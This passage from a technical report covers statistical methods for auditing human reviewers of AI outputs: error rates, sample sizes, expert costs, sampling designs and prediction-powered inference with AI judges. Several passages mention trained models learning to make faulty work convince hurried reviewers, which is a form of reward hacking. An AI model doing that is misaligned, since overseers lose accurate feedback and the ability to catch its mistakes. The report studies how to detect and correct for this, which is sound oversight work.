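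Developers can look for some of these problems without a new audit. If α and β are right, the approval rate must lie between α and 1 − β, and the average corrected reward must lie between 0 and 1. In the example above, the approval rate rises to 95.2%, just above the 95% limit, which shows that the old values of α and β no longer apply. This check catches only large errors, so it would miss the false rise from 50% to 75%.

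| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| α varies widely between kinds of fault | Convincing mistakes get through | Have careful reviewers label that kind of work |
| J differs between model versions | The versions make different mistakes | Estimate the error rates for each version |
| Approvals rise but test results and bug reports do not improve | Mistakes have become harder to spot, or reviewers more lenient | Re-review recent outputs |
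| The average corrected reward is below 0 or above 1 | The error rates are out of date or came from unsuitable items | Stop using the correction until a new audit |

A new audit is needed when the model, the reviewers, the tasks or the way the software displays outputs changes. Some products change too fast for a separate audit each time. Cursor, for example, can release a new version of Composer about every five hours. Auditors can instead send a small random share of each version's approvals and rejections to re-reviewers and estimate the error rates from the most recent few weeks. Cai and colleagues similarly recheck some of their answer checker's rejections at every training step and average the results over recent steps. Using a longer period gives steadier estimates but takes longer to reveal a change.

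Planted items can help explain why re-review finds more bad approvals among recent outputs. If reviewers still catch the same share of old planted items, the model's mistakes have probably become harder to spot. If reviewers miss more of the old items, they have become more lenient. Old items alone would not reveal that the model's mistakes have become harder to spot, so auditors should keep adding mistakes from the latest model.

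Re-reviewers need enough time and the right tools, because a model that has learned to convince hurried reviewers can also convince hurried re-reviewers. Wen and colleagues could detect the change because they checked each program against an average of 34 tests and took the correct answers to the reading questions from people who had no time limit.

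## How many items to audit, and what it costs

If φ is near 5%, auditors can estimate it to within 5 percentage points by re-reviewing about 73 approvals, but they need about 456 to get within 2 points. Each re-review takes an expert's time, so it helps to decide beforehand which questions need a precise answer.

### Sample size

The usual formula for estimating a proportion is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

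Here n is the number of items, p is the expected proportion, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. For a φ of 5% and a margin of 2 points, n = 3.84 × 0.0475 ÷ 0.0004 = 456. Halving the margin quadruples the number of items needed. Auditors have to guess φ in advance, perhaps from a small pilot, and a low guess leaves them with too few items. If φ turns out to be 10%, the same margin requires 864 items.

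The 73-item audit gives only a rough estimate of how often the reviewer approves bad work. If 4 of the 73 approvals are bad, the 95% Wilson interval for that rate runs from 2% to 13%, so the reviewer could be careful or careless.

Auditors can use a smaller sample when the log is short. If a reviewer has given only 1,000 approvals and the auditors want to estimate φ for those alone, 313 items give the same margin of error as 456 from a very long log. The smaller sample is enough for a developer who wants to correct existing labels, but not for one who wants to predict how the reviewer will behave next month.

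If re-reviewers find no bad approvals among n, the upper 95% limit for φ is about 3/n. The chance of finding none is (1 − φ)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when φ is roughly 3/n. So 60 good approvals in a row suggest that φ is below 5%, and 300 suggest that it is below 1%. Auditors can't count on a clean result, though, because even a reviewer with a φ of 1% has a 45% chance of at least one bad approval among 60.

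Comparing two reviewers takes more items than checking one against a fixed limit, because both reviewers' estimates have sampling error. With about 430 approvals from each reviewer, an audit has an 80% chance (its power) of distinguishing a φ of 5% from one of 10%. Checking one reviewer with a φ of 10% against a fixed limit of 5% takes about 185 items.

All these numbers are for re-reviewers who are always right. If they miss 10% of bad outputs and wrongly reject 10% of good ones, estimating a φ of 5% to within 2 points takes about 1,800 items, even if the auditors know both error rates exactly. Making the re-reviewers more accurate can therefore be more cost-effective than adding items.

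### Expert hours

Re-reviewing 456 approvals for each of 50 reviewers means judging 22,800 items. At 20 minutes each, this takes 7,600 hours, or more than four experts working full time for a year. If an expert costs $100 an hour, the audit costs $760,000.

The 20 minutes and the $100 are assumptions, and the cost is proportional to both. Reviewing shell commands at two minutes each would take 760 hours, while reviewing code changes at an hour each would take 22,800. Wen and colleagues gave people up to ten minutes to judge a program, and at ten minutes per item the audit would take 3,800 hours. But those people approved 48% of the trained model's faulty programs, so such a short limit could make the audit unreliable.

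The time between opening and merging a code change is a poor guide to how long a review takes, because it includes any time the change spent waiting for someone to look at it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the median time to merge agent-written changes rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to between two and three hours by early 2026. Auditors can get a better figure by timing their own re-reviewers on the first 30 or so items. They should use the mean, because a few very slow reviews can add a lot to the total without affecting the median.

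### Why α costs more than φ

Every re-reviewed approval helps to estimate φ, but only bad outputs help to estimate α, the rate at which a reviewer approves bad work. If α is 50%, auditors need the reviewer's verdicts on 96 bad outputs to estimate it to within 10 percentage points. If only 5% of outputs are bad, they would have to re-review about 1,920 outputs to find that many.

They can reduce this by using the approval rate from the whole log, as the formulas for α and β do, and by choosing the best mix of approvals and rejections. For a reviewer with an α of 50% and a β of 5%, about 1,310 re-reviews are then enough, which would still take one person 437 hours. If 20% of outputs were bad, 276 re-reviews would be enough.

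Auditors can avoid the search by planting 96 bad outputs. They can reuse the same 96 for all 50 reviewers, though reviewers may warn each other about them. If building and checking each item takes an hour, the set requires 96 expert hours, plus the time reviewers spend judging it.

The main drawback of planting items is delay. If each reviewer gets one bad item a week, collecting 96 verdicts would take nearly two years with one reviewer, or about five weeks with a team of 20. Estimating β also requires known-good items, which auditors can plant more often.

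### How audit errors affect corrected rewards

Dividing a label by J divides its variance by J². This makes the variance about 5 times larger for the low group of disability judges (J = 0.46) and about 19 times larger for the high group (J = 0.23). In the earlier example, however, the high group's corrected labels had only about 11 times the variance of perfect labels, because a reviewer who approves nearly everything gives labels that vary little before correction.

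Collecting more labels averages out this noise, but it does not average out errors in α and β, because the same mistaken rates apply to every label the reviewer gives. Lee and colleagues derive a variance formula that includes both. In the terms used here, the variance of the estimated share of good outputs is

[A(1 − A)/n + (1 − g)² × α(1 − α)/m₀ + g² × β(1 − β)/m₁] ÷ J²

where A is the approval rate, g is the share of good outputs, n is the number of logged labels, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good items used to measure α and β. As n grows, the first term disappears but the other two remain.

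Suppose auditors test both reviewers from the earlier example, the lenient one for settings changes and the strict one for code edits, on 96 bad and 96 good items each. The work they reviewed was 60% good in both cases. Even with unlimited labels, the corrected average reward has a standard error of 10.6 points for settings changes and 7.1 points for code edits. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of 12.7 points, so its 95% margin is about 25 points. The raw labels got this difference wrong by 28 points, so an audit of this size could leave much of the original bias in place or reverse it.

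Auditors would need about 620 bad and 620 good items per reviewer to reduce the standard error of the difference to 5 points. This much testing makes sense only for a few reviewers who supply a large share of the labels.

### When to discard a reviewer's labels

A developer should leave out a reviewer's labels when the confidence interval for J includes zero. For a reviewer with the high group's error rates, 20 bad and 20 good test items give a J of 0.23 plus or minus 0.23, so the interval extends to about zero. With 96 of each, the margin shrinks to 0.10, and correction becomes possible.

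If the developer only wants to know how much of a batch of work is good, they can often get a more precise answer by discarding the labels and having experts judge a random sample, even when J is clearly positive. The same is true with imperfect re-reviewers. By Lee and colleagues' formulas, if half of the outputs are good and the reviewer's two error rates are equal, correcting the labels is better only if J is above 0.71, even with unlimited labels. If 90% are good, J has to be above 0.86. None of the three groups of disability judges has a J close to these thresholds.

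Training also needs rewards for many individual outputs, and experts can't judge them all. Corrected labels may still be worth using for these rewards when J is well below 0.71, but a reviewer with a low J adds little information. Suppose 5 reviewers in a team of 50 have the high group's error rates, the other 45 have the low group's, and everyone gives the same number of labels. The five supply 10% of the labels but only about 5% of the information, measured by the inverse of the variance. The developer can drop the five if others do the same kind of work, which avoids auditing them again every time the model changes. But if the five are the only people who review database changes, dropping their labels would leave the model with no feedback on those changes.

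### Pooling reviewers

The quickest way to audit a team is to draw one random sample from everyone's approvals. Auditing 456 items then gives the team's φ to within 2 points and takes 152 hours instead of 7,600. But with about nine items per reviewer, the auditors learn almost nothing about any individual, and shrinkage would put nearly everyone close to the team's average. A pooled audit that also included rejections would give only average error rates, and using those made the bias worse in the example of settings changes and code edits.

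A two-stage audit takes more work but can identify lenient individuals. Auditors first re-review 50 approvals from each person, then re-review more from anyone with four or more bad approvals. A reviewer with a φ of 10% has a 75% chance of reaching the second stage, and one with a φ of 5% has a 24% chance. If 10 of the 50 reviewers have a φ of 10% and the rest have 5%, about 17 will reach it. Extending their samples to 456 items each brings the total for both stages to about 9,400 re-reviews, or 3,100 hours. This is less than half the work of a full audit, but it misses a quarter of the lenient reviewers.

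### Choosing which items to check

Checking risky items at a higher rate also saves effort, up to a point. In the earlier example of stratified sampling, 2% of 9,000 routine approvals and 20% of 1,000 high-risk approvals were bad. Checking 150 of each gave hardly any improvement over a simple random sample of 300. The most efficient division is proportional to each stratum's size multiplied by its standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of bad approvals. The standard deviation is 0.14 for routine approvals and 0.40 for high-risk ones, so the best division of 300 items is 228 routine and 72 high-risk.

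With that division, an audit of about 226 items would be as precise as a simple random sample of 300, so it would need a quarter fewer items. But the estimate for the high-risk approvals would be less precise than with the equal split, because only about 54 of the 226 items would be high-risk.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to individual items. Its method uses earlier audits to estimate how uncertain the human verdict is on each new item, and sends the more uncertain items to a person more often. Every item keeps some chance of selection, so sampling weights can correct for the uneven selection. In a simulation, the method needed about 10% fewer human labels than uniform sampling to reach the same precision. Choosing items on which AI judges disagreed did worse than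 uniform sampling. AI judges can disagree about items that people find easy, and can all make the same mistake on items that people find hard.

The best division between approvals and rejections depends on which error rate matters. For estimating α, the most efficient ratio of approvals to rejections is

√[(1 − α)(1 − β) ÷ (αβ)]

For an α of 50% and a β of 5%, the best mix is about 4.4 approvals for every rejection when estimating α, and 4.4 rejections for every approval when estimating β. An equal split is a reasonable compromise when auditors need both, though if 20% of outputs are bad, it raises the number of re-reviews needed for α from 276 to 384. Auditors who need only φ should re-review only approvals.

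### Stopping early

If auditors use ordinary confidence intervals, checking the results as they arrive and stopping once the answer looks clear makes false alarms more likely. Testing ten times at the 5% level during an audit raises the chance of a false alarm to about 19%.

Gao and colleagues use intervals that remain valid however often someone checks them, but these have to be wider. In a simulation with about 2,000 human labels, their average width was 5.4 points, compared with 3.4 for an interval calculated once at the end. Narrowing them to 3.4 points would take roughly two and a half times as many labels.

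The option to stop at any time also required extra labels in their test on real data. They estimated how often an AI judge agreed with human preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. Their method needed about 870 human labels for an interval 10 percentage points wide, and the best competing method that also allows early stopping needed about 1,100. But with an agreement rate of about 62%, a simple random sample of fixed size would have needed only about 360 labels and no model, so the option to stop at any time added more labels than the models saved.

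These tests involved proportions of 50% to 62%, so they don't show how well the method works when φ is 5%. The method also assumes that the human labels are correct and that the mix of outputs stays the same, but the mix will probably change if the developer keeps releasing new versions.

Auditors who want the option to stop early can plan two checks in advance, one halfway through and one at the end, and require about 97% confidence at each. For the comparison between reviewers with a φ of 5% and 10%, this raises the maximum from about 430 items per reviewer to about 480, but the auditors can stop at 240 if the first check reaches that confidence.

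### Using a model as the first re-reviewer

An AI model can re-review thousands of approvals cheaply, and experts can then check a random subset to measure its mistakes. Prediction-powered inference combines the two sets of verdicts by taking the model's estimate for the items no expert checked and subtracting the model's average error on the items experts checked. This is the same idea as correcting an average reward with audit differences, but with the model's verdicts in place of the logged labels.

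Suppose a model flags 9% of 9,600 approvals as bad. On another 400, chosen at random, it flags 40 (10%), while experts find that 22 (5.5%) are bad. The model's estimate is 4.5 points too high on the checked items, so the corrected estimate of φ is 9% − 4.5%, or 4.5%.

This trusts the model too much if its verdicts are only loosely related to the experts'. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the model a weight, λ:

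φ = experts' average + λ × (model's average on unchecked items − model's average on checked items)

With λ = 1, this is ordinary prediction-powered inference, and with λ = 0, it does not use the model. With λ = 0.5, the example gives 5.5% + 0.5 × (9% − 10%) = 5%. The method sets λ to minimize the variance.

The table shows how many approvals experts have to check with each of these methods, and with the Rogan–Gladen correction, to estimate a φ of 5% to within 2 points if model verdicts are free and unlimited. It uses variance formulas from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

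| Method | Model catches 80% of bad outputs and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones | Model catches 90% and wrongly rejects 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 456 | 456 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 907 | 169 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 539 | 139 |
| PPI++ | 303 | 123 |

Two of the three methods that use the first model need more expert checks than auditing without a model, even though the model seems quite accurate. Good outputs are so common that its false alarms outnumber the bad outputs it catches. PPI++, the third method, still reduces the expert work by a third because it gives the model a weight of only about 0.45.

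Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples, prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. They also show that for yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. In their simulations, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of ordinary prediction-powered inference.

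The benefit was much smaller with real judges. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to predict which of two models' answers people preferred on Chatbot Arena. They had 414 to 494 human verdicts for each of three pairs of models and used a random tenth of each set for calibration. The judges' J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with ordinary prediction-powered inference, and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. The 41 to 49 human verdicts alone would have given intervals of about 24 to 26 points, so these judges saved no human work.

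Lee and colleagues reached a similar result with the Rogan–Gladen correction. None of the seven AI judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the correction to beat using human verdicts alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier comparison of models' answers, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

Correction can also make results worse when there are too few human labels. Lee and colleagues ranked six models by how often people preferred their answers, and repeated this with 100 random divisions of the data. GPT-4.1's raw verdicts produced the correct order 86% of the time. Correcting them with a tenth of the human labels reduced this to 46%, because the correction added more error from noise than it removed from bias. With 40% of the labels set aside for calibration, the corrected verdicts produced the correct order 75% of the time and the raw ones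 61%. For the less accurate Gemini 3 Flash, even the smaller calibration set helped, raising the share of correct rankings from 0% to 37%.

Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing calibration items between bad and good outputs is

bad items ÷ good items = (share the judge rejects ÷ share it accepts) × √(α ÷ β)

Here α and β are the judge's error rates. The auditors estimate them from a pilot of about ten items of each kind, then choose the remaining items to fit the rule. The approximation works best when both rates are low.

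Lee and colleagues report that about 200 calibration items can be enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. In that example the estimated score is zero, so the interval can't extend below it. If two-thirds of the outputs were good, an interval that narrow would require about 540 calibration items with the same judge, by their variance formula, or about 340 items with human verdicts alone.

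The Rogan–Gladen correction still has one advantage, because it works even when the calibration items and the log contain different shares of bad outputs. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased in that case. Auditors who can draw a random subset of current approvals should therefore use PPI++, while those who have only planted or older items need Rogan–Gladen.

As in adjudication, the random subset must include approvals the model accepted as well as those it flagged. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work that applies prediction-powered inference to AI evaluation assumes a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results. Auditors who change the plan as results come in need a method designed for that, such as the one by Gao and colleagues.

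Adding more AI judges may not help much if they make the same mistakes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that correlated errors can leave a panel with only a few effective votes. The method in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) divides a fixed budget among judges that differ in cost and accuracy. When the budget is larger, it shifts from cheap models towards more accurate and expensive ones. If a judge is much better at some kinds of output than others, auditors can use an extension of the method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) to estimate its errors separately for each kind.

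### What different budgets can establish

The table assumes 20 minutes per item, accurate re-reviewers and no help from a model. Each row shows what auditors could learn if they spent the whole budget on that row's question. The row for α also assumes that 5% of outputs are bad, that α is 50% and β is 5%, and that auditors use the best mix of approvals and rejections.

| | 100 items | 1,000 items | 10,000 items |
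|---|---|---|---|
| Expert time | 33 hours | 333 hours | 3,333 hours |
| Team's φ, if near 5% | ±4.3 points | ±1.4 points | ±0.4 points |
| Team's α | ±36 points | ±11 points | ±4 points |
| φ of each of 50 reviewers, if near 5% | No useful estimate | 1% to 24%, if 1 of 20 items is bad | About ±3 points |
| Reviewers whose φ auditors can estimate to within 2 points | None | 2 | 21 |
| Best use | Finding out whether the team has a serious problem | Measuring the team's φ, or comparing two reviewers | Finding the most lenient reviewers, or measuring the team's α |
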